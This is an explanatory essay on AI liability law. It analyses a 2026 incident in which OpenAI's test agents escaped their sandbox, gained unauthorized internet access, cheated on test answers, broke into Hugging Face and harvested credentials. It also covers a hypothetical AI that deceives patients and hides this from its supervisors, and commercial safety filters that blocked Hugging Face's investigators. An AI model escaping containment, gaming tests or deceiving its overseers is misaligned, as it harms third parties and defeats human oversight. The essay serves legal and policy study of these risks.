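The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The new rules cover products that companies put on the market after that date, and the 1985 rules still govern older ones.

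Victims don't have to prove negligence, but they must prove a defect, damage and a causal link. The directive makes this easier. If a victim presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The company can rebut either presumption. The daughter would be much better placed under these rules than in a US negligence case.

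The directive also ends countries' option to cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products at €70 million or more. But it leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so the hospital itself can't. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or damage to property used only for work. Free and open-source software is exempt unless its developer supplies it in the course of business. A developer may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although countries can limit that defence. Developers of rapidly changing models will presumably rely on this defence often.

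A separate AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped people who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The hospital would therefore have to rely on its country's negligence law and that country's rules on access to evidence.

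### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

A company that blasts rock with dynamite usually has to pay for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. Some scholars, including Renee Henson and Gabriel Weil, would apply the same principle to advanced AI. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, sets two conditions for this kind of liability. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be a matter of common usage.

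Supporters can argue that frontier AI meets the first condition because nobody knows how to make a model refuse every dangerous request. Strict liability would also avoid the dispute over the filter. The jury wouldn't have to decide which precautions are worthwhile, because a developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes has its own reason to work that out. Opponents can reply that a possible harm can be severe without being a highly significant risk. The laboratory trial of novices described earlier doesn't show such a risk from the models it tested, though the newer cyber results make the supporters' argument easier.

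The question of common usage is more difficult. Driving kills many people, but it isn't legally abnormally dangerous because so many people drive. An activity can also count as common usage when only a few companies carry it out but almost everyone depends on it, as with electricity lines. OpenAI could point to the many people who regularly use its products. A plaintiff would answer that the relevant activity is training and releasing a frontier model, which only a handful of companies do, rather than using a chatbot. The test has no clear rule for choosing between these descriptions. The plaintiff's is more persuasive when the developer hasn't released the model, since the public isn't using it yet.

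Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability makes a developer pay for harm from its models while outsiders receive much of the benefit. Suppose a tool for finding software flaws would earn its developer $10 million and save hospitals and others $100 million that the developer can't collect. Even if the developer took reasonable care, criminals would use the tool to do an expected $20 million of damage. Society would gain $90 million from the release, but under strict liability the developer would expect to lose $10 million and would keep the tool to itself. Under negligence, it could release the tool because it wouldn't be liable for the damage if it had taken reasonable care.

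Without the $100 million benefit, the example favours strict liability, because the tool would do more harm than good but the developer could still profit under a negligence rule by releasing it carefully. Courts usually judge how carefully a company carries out an activity and seldom ask whether it should have done less of it. The better rule therefore depends partly on how much a model benefits people who don't pay for it, which a court can't easily measure.

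Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue for different approaches to different AI harms. One way to separate these harms is Arnold's list of catastrophic misuses for which developers would be strictly liable. This would exempt everyday uses of AI from strict liability, but it would still discourage developers from releasing a good defensive tool that attackers could also use.

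### What judges can change

Courts can remove several of these obstacles without new legislation, because judges made much of this law and can revise it. They can treat an app as a product, as the *Garcia* court did, and infer carelessness from a malfunction. They can also extend the duty of care to some financial losses and require less proof of causation when a model's opacity makes ordinary proof impossible. US courts could also classify frontier development as abnormally dangerous, although I think most would hesitate while it is so unclear whether the activity counts as common usage.

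A legislature can also decide a legal question before anyone sues, as California did by barring defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Judges have to wait for a suitable case, and the parties may settle before the judge can rule. If the first suitable case follows a catastrophe, a better rule will come too late to protect the victims. The possibility of such a rule may still have some effect on developers beforehand, because a court might adopt it and apply it to what they had already done.

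Legislation is needed to remove other obstacles. Courts can't change the limits of the EU directive or Britain's 1987 Act, and they are poorly placed to create a compensation fund or detailed rules for dividing liability among dozens of companies. Above all, they can't generally order a developer to investigate a danger before someone has a claim. A statute could require developers to test for specified catastrophic risks, give the results to a regulator, and keep a copy of every version they release. The daughter's expert would then at least have a model to run the experiment on.

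## How existing law applied to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Unlike the hospital attack, this one was real, but it injured nobody and did little lasting damage. Lawyers, state officials and a nonprofit advocacy group have since tried to apply existing laws to it.

### What happened

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. The most capable was an experimental model the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, and it relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Agents stuck on these tasks left the environment and looked for the answers elsewhere.

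Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the rest from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Dubach, a blogger who summarised the company's later report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after agents cause an outage, then repairs the system and resumes testing |
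| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's live systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover the agents' activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to reports by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research described in The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recorded 17,613 actions. The agents obtained some private data and several of the company's credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets. Such changes could have spread the damage to many of the organisations that use them.

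Accounts of who discovered the attack conflict. OpenAI says that its own monitoring detected it and that it then notified Hugging Face. But according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned of the problem from Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, the agents kept breaking into OpenAI's internal network for six days after Hugging Face had shut them out.

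### Whether anyone committed a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), passed in 1986, is the main US federal law against hacking. Under the act, a person commits a crime by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it, or by knowingly sending code and intentionally causing damage by doing so. Intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and recklessly causing damage is also a crime. Recklessness generally means being aware of a serious risk and taking it anyway.

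Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, so it is hard to identify anyone who intended the access. The Justice Department also expects its prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, who once led a cybersecurity unit at the department, said he would not consider a charge under the current statute (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

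One agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," about its group's attack. If a human employee had written that, it would be strong evidence that the employee knew the attack was unauthorized. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But a court can't convict an agent, and no established rule treats an agent's text as evidence of what the company knew.

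An analysis on Mondaq (2026) argues that OpenAI's conduct could count as reckless. A prosecutor could say that OpenAI disregarded a known risk when it told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, switched off safeguards and left the model a restricted connection to the outside world. The analysis cites *United States v. Morris*, in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread across a network and damaged computers. It also cites a civil case against Porsche over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged a car.

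In both cases the access was intentional and only the damage was unintended, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents contained. Morris deliberately released his program into a network of other people's computers, and Porsche meant to update the car. The recklessness offence still requires intentional access, so a prosecutor would have to argue that running agents likely to break in somewhere amounts to intending the break-in.

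Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, makes a version of that argument. He thinks that only the first company to suffer such an incident can claim ignorance, and that later ones are at least "knowing". This would be more persuasive about OpenAI's next attack than about this one. Even then, a delivery company knows that some of its drivers will speed, but it doesn't intend each offence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He told AFP that the company would have to be substantially certain that a crime would occur, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

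Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew the source. Prosecutors had brought no charges by mid-October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). President Trump had ordered the Justice Department in June to prioritize hacking cases involving AI, but the order doesn't change what prosecutors have to prove.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have announced a bill to fill the gap. Someone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if it recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to use reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. The developer rule is close to negligence, so a developer's liability would depend on reasonable care rather than intention.

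### If the agent had been an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for wrongful harm that an employee causes in the course of the job, even if the employer chose, trained and supervised that person carefully. Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* that OpenAI would have been liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. An AI agent is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care, so it has committed no legal wrong for which OpenAI could be vicariously liable. Hugging Face would instead have to show that OpenAI or its staff were careless.

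Weil also considers what would happen if the law did give AI systems such duties. Employers are not responsible for everything their employees do. A nightclub is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil thinks the agents resembled the bouncer at the door because they were pursuing a high test score, the goal OpenAI had set.

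OpenAI's account, published about a month after Weil wrote, complicates this. Most of the agents had already found the answers by cheating, and they carried on because they wrongly assumed the test would also check how they had found them. That still looks like an employee doing an assigned job badly. But some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. A court could reasonably treat those agents more like the second bouncer.

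Comparing AI agents to employees is awkward for catastrophic risk because a company would become less responsible as its agents moved further from the work it gave them. Weil accepts that vicarious liability probably wouldn't cover a model pursuing an unintended goal it acquired in training, although many people fear that kind of model most. This is one reason to prefer his proposal of strict liability for frontier developers.

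### What California's AB 316 changes

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). OpenAI therefore couldn't defeat a lawsuit just by saying that the agents acted on their own.

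AB 316 removes a defence but does not create a new claim. In a negligence case, Hugging Face would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless and that this carelessness caused the harm. OpenAI could still argue that the test environment was a reasonable precaution, or that the escape was unforeseeable.

In July, Weil thought carelessness would be difficult to prove, because testing a less restricted model has real benefits and OpenAI's precautions did not look obviously careless. OpenAI's August disclosures strengthen the case against it. The company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams had seen unauthorized internet use in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how the agents had been communicating, and they resumed the tests within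 days.

Pausing the tests for longer would probably have cost OpenAI little compared with the harm from a serious break-in. Under Judge Hand's comparison of costs and risks, even a small reduction in the danger could have justified the delay. OpenAI may reply that the right people lacked the information, but ignorance isn't a safe defence to negligence. As Calo told AFP, future plaintiffs will find it easier to show that such an attack was foreseeable, because one has now happened.

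AB 316 is less useful when a law requires the plaintiff to prove knowledge as part of the claim. A company that says "we didn't know" is then arguing that the plaintiff has failed to prove the case, which is different from raising the defence that AB 316 abolished.

### Who could sue, and who did

Hugging Face had the most straightforward claim, but on 31 July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it would not take legal action "at this time", although he also said that companies whose mistakes lead to cyberattacks should be accountable. He had already said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Lawsuits can deter carelessness only if victims are willing to sue, and a victim that works with the defendant may prefer to cooperate.

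On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful or unfair business practices. LASST alleged that OpenAI had broken the state's own hacking law, which also applies only to knowing access. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that the agents acted "knowingly" and that OpenAI's staff either knew or were wilfully blind.

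To accept the allegation about the agents, a court would have to do something new. The allegation about the staff is more conventional, but wilful blindness generally means deliberately avoiding the truth, and OpenAI's staff may simply have missed what the May warning meant. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST must also show that it has standing, the right to bring the case. Hugging Face is not part of the suit (Business Today, *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*), and a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack.

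California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a medical association in 2023. The court required the organization to have spent the resources on its existing mission and not on preparing the lawsuit. These two uses may be hard to distinguish for a group whose mission is legal advocacy. LASST wants an injunction, a court order restricting OpenAI's conduct, so a victory would not compensate Hugging Face.

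California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue without showing a loss of his own. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for misleading the public about its safety precautions and for creating a public nuisance, which is a harm to a community or a large number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. It says the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

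The nuisance claim matters for catastrophic harm because, if judges accept that dangerous testing is itself a public nuisance, a state could ask a court to require safer testing before anyone has an injury to sue over. Judges may reject California's claim because the danger has so far caused modest damage.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). It has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalty would be

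$$80 \times \$2{,}500 \times 2 = \$400{,}000,$$

which would hardly trouble a company of OpenAI's size. If it instead counted each of the 17,613 actions against Hugging Face, the total would be about $88 million. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum.

Other nonprofits asked for much more on 12 November, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies to freeze the development of advanced AI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026). By late November, no ruling on the merits had been reported in any of these cases.

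### Why SB 53 did not require a report

SB 53, California's law on frontier developers, requires them to report certain safety incidents to the state. Officials said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's wording supports them, since loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. One could argue that this attack showed such a risk, since OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot".

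The exemption made little difference to what the public learned this time, because both companies disclosed the attack. It would matter more if neither company wanted publicity, or if the victim never noticed the attack. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found three break-ins by its own models. Two of the three victims had not detected them.

A legislature can close this gap by lowering the threshold. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has asked the state to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. On 4 September, the lawmakers who wrote the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws responded to the attack by asking AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development. They expected the technology to advance faster than governments could act,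 according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

### Which safeguards worked

Private companies did nearly all of the practical work, and the law's contribution has mostly come afterwards.

| Function | What the companies did | What US law contributed by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | OpenAI isolated the test, but the agents got out | It required no outside approval for the test |
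| Detect | Hugging Face found the attack, and OpenAI identified the source | SB 53 did not require a report |
| Deter | OpenAI took some precautions, for reasons that may have included liability | The threat of lawsuits did not prevent the attack |
| Compensate | Neither company announced a payment | No court had awarded damages |
| Correct | Both companies fixed flaws, and OpenAI locked away the main model | California and LASST had asked judges to order further changes |

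Deterrence is the hardest of these to judge. A failed precaution doesn't show that the law had no effect, because OpenAI might have taken fewer precautions without the threat of a lawsuit. The attack may also make companies more careful. Mondaq's analysis advises them to record who approved each reduction in safeguards and why, since a documented risk assessment can help defeat a charge of recklessness. Keeping these records could make companies consider the risks before a test begins, or it could improve only their documentation.

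Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. This is a small, real example of a safeguard hindering defenders, the problem that complicated the case for the hospital filter.

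### How far the lessons extend to a catastrophe

Weil observes that this incident had none of the usual practical obstacles to a lawsuit. OpenAI identified itself, published evidence of its decisions and could afford to pay damages. Hugging Face had not discovered which model attacked it, despite examining more than 17,000 recorded events. If a criminal had been running an open-weight model, there might have been no company to come forward. After a much larger attack, the defendant could also have too little money to cover the damages.

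The agents' narrow aim also limited the damage. They were looking for test answers, and Weil argues that nothing else restrained them once they had escaped. Someone with the same access who wanted to corrupt popular models could have done far more damage. Hugging Face also had a capable security team, which a small hospital or water company may not have.

In other respects, the law might be stronger in a catastrophe than it looks here. The problem of intention largely disappears when a person tells an agent to attack, because the CFAA already covers that person. Deaths would trigger SB 53's reporting duty and give prosecutors a stronger reason to test the recklessness argument. Bereaved families would also be less likely than Hugging Face to decide against suing. But all of these responses would begin after people had died, and in July no US law required an outsider to check the test environment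 before OpenAI switched the safeguards off.

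## When the damage exceeds what the developer can pay

After a catastrophe, victims might win every lawsuit and still recover only a small part of their losses, because a company can't pay more than it has. A company that can't pay the full damages a court could award is called judgment-proof. Being judgment-proof also affects how the company behaves beforehand, since it changes which precautions are worth the money.

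### Why the threat stops growing

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how limited assets affect the precautions people take. In his example, someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident will treat a possible liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything he has.

In Shavell's model, $x$ is the cost of taking care, $p(x)$ is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and $L$ is the loss. Society does best when

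$$x + p(x)L$$

is as small as possible. If a company's assets $A$ are less than $L$, and it is liable for any harm it causes, it will instead minimise

$$x + p(x)A.$$

The second expression doesn't include the loss, so once a possible disaster is large enough to ruin the company, making it ten times larger gives the company no further financial reason to prevent it.

Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and each year runs a 0.1% risk of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected liability is only

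$$0.001 \times \$50\text{ billion} = \$50\text{ million}.$$

A precaution that halves the risk would save society $500 million a year but save the company only $25 million. If the precaution costs $300 million, society should want it, but the company will refuse. The threat of ruin would still lead the company to pay up to $25 million to halve the risk, which is a twentieth of what the reduction is worth to society.

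Shavell also points out that a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause may take up an activity it should have avoided. His example is an electric utility that has only $100 million to lose and therefore builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Similarly, a developer might release a model it should have withheld, even if it handles the release carefully.

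In his model, the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes reasonable care is not liable. In the example, the precaution pays for itself under strict liability only if the company has at least $600 billion, since 0.05% of that is $300 million. Under negligence, the threshold is $300 billion, because the precaution removes the company's whole 0.1% chance of losing its assets. A developer with $50 billion is far below both thresholds. But a later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that the ranking of the two rules reverses if care costs money rather than effort.

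These calculations assume that the company cares only about money. Its managers presumably also want to avoid killing people, and that may motivate them more than the $25 million does. The calculations also depend on the company's size. Alphabet, Google's parent, has a market value above both thresholds, so the problem is less severe for Google than for a start-up.

### What was left at Character.AI

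Market value can be a poor guide to what victims could collect. Character.AI, the company Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*. On 12 October 2026 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganization. It estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*.

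The lawsuits were only one cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy, and the company would have been in serious trouble even if nobody had sued. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and it also blamed the price of computing power and AI talent. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as 404 Media reported them. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its total monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million.

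The lawsuits made the company harder to rescue. Before the bankruptcy filing, its investment banker approached 28 possible buyers. According to National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11*, they liked the product and its users, but the litigation and the regulators' investigations put them off.

On 2 December the company announced that a new firm called Smirks and Pangs would buy its app and business for $24.7 million in cash, and that Disney would pay $20 million for a technology licence (CNA, *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*). Together the sales would raise an amount equal to about 4% of the company's 2023 valuation, or roughly five months of its losses. A judge still had to approve them at a hearing set for 7 December. On 3 December the state attorneys general opposing the sales asked for a week's delay (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay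 Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*).

Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits over earlier conduct, and the plaintiffs must instead claim a share of whatever money is left. State governments can still seek orders against unlawful conduct, but they may be unable to collect money judgments. A buyer can often acquire the developer's assets free of old claims, although it is responsible for what it does with them afterwards.

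Character.AI had reached preliminary settlements with five families, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not cover how the court would treat the lawsuits, so it is unclear what the families will receive from the company.

Families who also have a claim against Google, which joined the January settlements, are in a better position. Google's 2024 deal to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders was worth $2.7 billion (Fortune, 2026), about 60 times what the two bankruptcy sales would raise. One remedy Shavell considers is extending liability to a richer company with ties to the one that caused the harm. This reduces risk only if the richer company can influence what the other one does.

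His other remedies have drawbacks too. Legislators could require a minimum level of assets, but this would exclude companies that could easily cover the expected losses they create. He imagines a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars in losses but has expected losses of only $100,000. An operator with $500,000 could cover them but would have to close if the minimum were $2 million. If frontier developers needed $1 trillion each, only a few very large companies could remain in the market.

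Safety regulation can require a precaution directly, but only if the regulator knows what to require, and the company doesn't pay for the risk that remains. The threat of prison may influence managers whose company has nothing more to lose, though imprisoning people is costly. Compulsory insurance would make the company pay for the risk every year through its premiums, if an insurer were willing to cover it.

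### Weil's remedy: pay at the near miss

Weil, the law professor who analysed OpenAI's liability for the Hugging Face attack, proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he accepts that nobody can collect full damages after a large enough catastrophe. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages to the usual compensation after a near miss, a smaller harm that reveals a risk of a much larger one.

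In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) imagines an AI system that recruits patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

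The reasoning is that the developer was lucky. A system that would deceive people for the sake of a drug trial might have done so for a more dangerous goal, and the developer probably couldn't have known that the system's failure would be so limited.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for one plaintiff's share:

$$S = N \times \frac{C_P}{C_T} \times \frac{E_P}{E_A}.$$

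Here $N$ is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate. $C_P$ is the plaintiff's compensation, and $C_T$ is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is related to the catastrophe. $E_P$ is an elasticity. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%. $E_A$ is the average elasticity over all the compensable harms.

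Suppose deception injured 50 of the patients, with an elasticity of 1, and an ordinary dosing error injured the other 50, with an elasticity of 0.2. The average elasticity is 0.6, so each deceived patient would receive about $33 million in punitive damages and each of the other patients about $7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but most of it is now for deception, the kind of failure that could have led to something worse.

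The proposal works only if the near miss causes a harm small enough for the developer to pay for, and if precautions against that harm also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk. Courts must be able to award punitive damages even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. The jury must base its estimate of the risk on what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or deployed the system.

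### How large the awards would have to be

The developer with $50 billion creates an expected loss of $1 billion a year and expects to pay $50 million of it, so near misses have to recover the remaining $950 million. If there is a 2% chance of a near miss each year, the award must be

$$\frac{\$950\text{ million}}{0.02} = \$47.5\text{ billion}.$$

The company can just about pay that. With a 1% chance, the award would have to be $95 billion, and the company would be judgment-proof again. The table shows the effect on the $300 million precaution, leaving aside ordinary compensation and assuming that the precaution halves both the chance of a near miss and the chance of a catastrophe.

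| Yearly chance of a near miss | Award needed | Most the company can pay | Company's yearly saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $47.5 billion | $47.5 billion | $500 million |
| 1% | $95 billion | $50 billion | $275 million |
| 0.5% | $190 billion | $50 billion | $150 million |
| None | No award possible | – | $25 million |

The company buys the precaution only in the first row. But liability that also covers near misses brings its incentive much closer to the right size than liability for the catastrophe alone does. If the precaution cost $200 million, it would be worthwhile for the company in the second row too.

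The size of each award must depend on the chance of a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit, because some victims never notice an attack and others, like Hugging Face, decide not to sue. If only half of all near misses end in an award, each award has to be twice as large as it would be if they all did.

The award in the drug trial example is too low for this reason. An award of $2 billion matches a $2 billion risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance of happening, the developer would have expected to pay $200 million. The formula avoids this mistake if $C_T$ is the harm expected *before* deployment, as Weil defines it, because $C_T$ is then $1 million rather than $10 million and the total award rises to $20 billion. But he also describes estimating $C_T$ by working out how much compensable harm the system "has actually done", which would bring the award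 back down to $2 billion. A legislature that adopted the formula would have to choose between these two measures.

### Constitutional limits

US courts traditionally allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which Weil thinks plaintiffs will rarely be able to prove in AI cases. State courts or legislatures could drop this requirement, since judges created it. The constitutional guarantee of due process is harder to overcome, because a statute can't override it.

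In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process. The $2 billion drug trial award is 200 times the compensation. An award of nine times the compensation would give the patients $90 million in total, less than a twentieth of that amount. At the same ratio, the $47.5 billion award would require a near miss that caused more than $5 billion of compensable harm, well above the House draft's threshold for a catastrophe.

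Weil replies that some precedents support high multiples. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme, like a near miss, could have caused a much larger loss. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court explained that the potential harm in such cases was harm to the plaintiff, and it ruled that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who were not in the drug trial. Unless the Supreme Court changes its approach, awards of the size Weil needs seem unlikely to survive an appeal.

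A tax on risky models would avoid the limits on punitive damages. Weil supports a carbon tax, but he says in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that AI has no equivalent of a ton of carbon dioxide. Every ton does the same damage, whereas two models of the same size may carry very different risks.

### Estimating a disaster that didn't happen

A jury has to estimate $N$ to calculate the award. Weil suggests that experts list the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would test whether the system is capable of it, estimate how likely the system would be to do it if capable, and multiply these probabilities by the harm. The sum is a lower bound because the list will be incomplete.

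He concedes that this is difficult, but juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and he doesn't think they need to be accurate. A company deciding whether to take a risk doesn't know which jury it will face, so random errors cancel out as long as juries are not biased in one direction.

This reply works for awards that the company can pay. With larger awards, the errors no longer cancel out, because the company pays in full when an award is too small but only in part when it is too large. Suppose the company has $50 billion, the correct award is $47.5 billion, and juries are equally likely to choose $5 billion or $90 billion. The average award is correct, but the company pays either $5 billion or its entire $50 billion. Its average payment is $27.5 billion, little more than half of the intended penalty.

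A fixed formula would give juries less room for error. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested one that raises damages according to how many items an incident matches on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds this formula arbitrary and notes that many of the items are matters of degree, so juries would need discretion anyway.

### Missing and suppressed warnings

Some catastrophes might come without any near miss. The first sign that a terrorist has used a model successfully could be an outbreak, and a system capable of deceiving its developers might behave well until it had the opportunity to do great harm. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil admits that his remedy fails if developers expect such cases. They would have too little incentive to reduce the risk, because the catastrophe would be too large for anyone to enforce a judgment. He sees no strong reason to think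 that warnings will be rare, but he offers little evidence that they will be common.

Weil designed the formula so that the proposal wouldn't reward developers for preventing lawsuits without making their models safer. A developer might, for example, train its model to avoid the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits while leaving its more dangerous tendencies in place. If the developer halves its compensable harm without reducing the catastrophic risk, $C_T$ falls by half and each remaining award doubles, so its expected punitive damages stay the same unless it eliminates the compensable harm completely.

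But doubling the award works only if the developer can pay it. The developer in the first row of the table expects to pay $950 million a year in punitive damages. If it reduces the chance of a near miss from 2% to 1% without becoming any safer, the award rises to $95 billion, but it can pay only $50 billion, so its expected payment falls to $500 million a year. Hiding warnings therefore saves it $450 million a year, while halving the real danger would save $500 million and might cost much more to do. A safety regulator that received reports of near misses could make warnings harder to hide, whether or not anybody sued.

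### Whether liability should come first

Weil wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung. They had argued that tort law, which covers negligence and strict liability, should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation, partly because it deals badly with very large harms. Weil agrees that existing law has this weakness but thinks punitive damages for near misses would correct it.

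They also worried that courts would develop the rules too slowly, and that an irrational developer might go ahead despite the threat of liability. Weil answers that a legislature could announce the rules in advance, since companies respond to the liability they expect and not only to court judgments. Compulsory insurance would address overconfidence by requiring the developer to convince a more cautious insurer first. Some object that strict liability would discourage useful inventions, and he replies that governments can subsidise those directly.

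Weil's main argument is that regulators may lack the knowledge they need. Like a jury, a regulator has to estimate the risk, but it must do so before anything has gone wrong, while a jury has seen how the system failed. The regulator also has to know which precautions work, and Weil doubts that anyone outside the leading developers does. Strict liability would give those developers a reason to look for new precautions.

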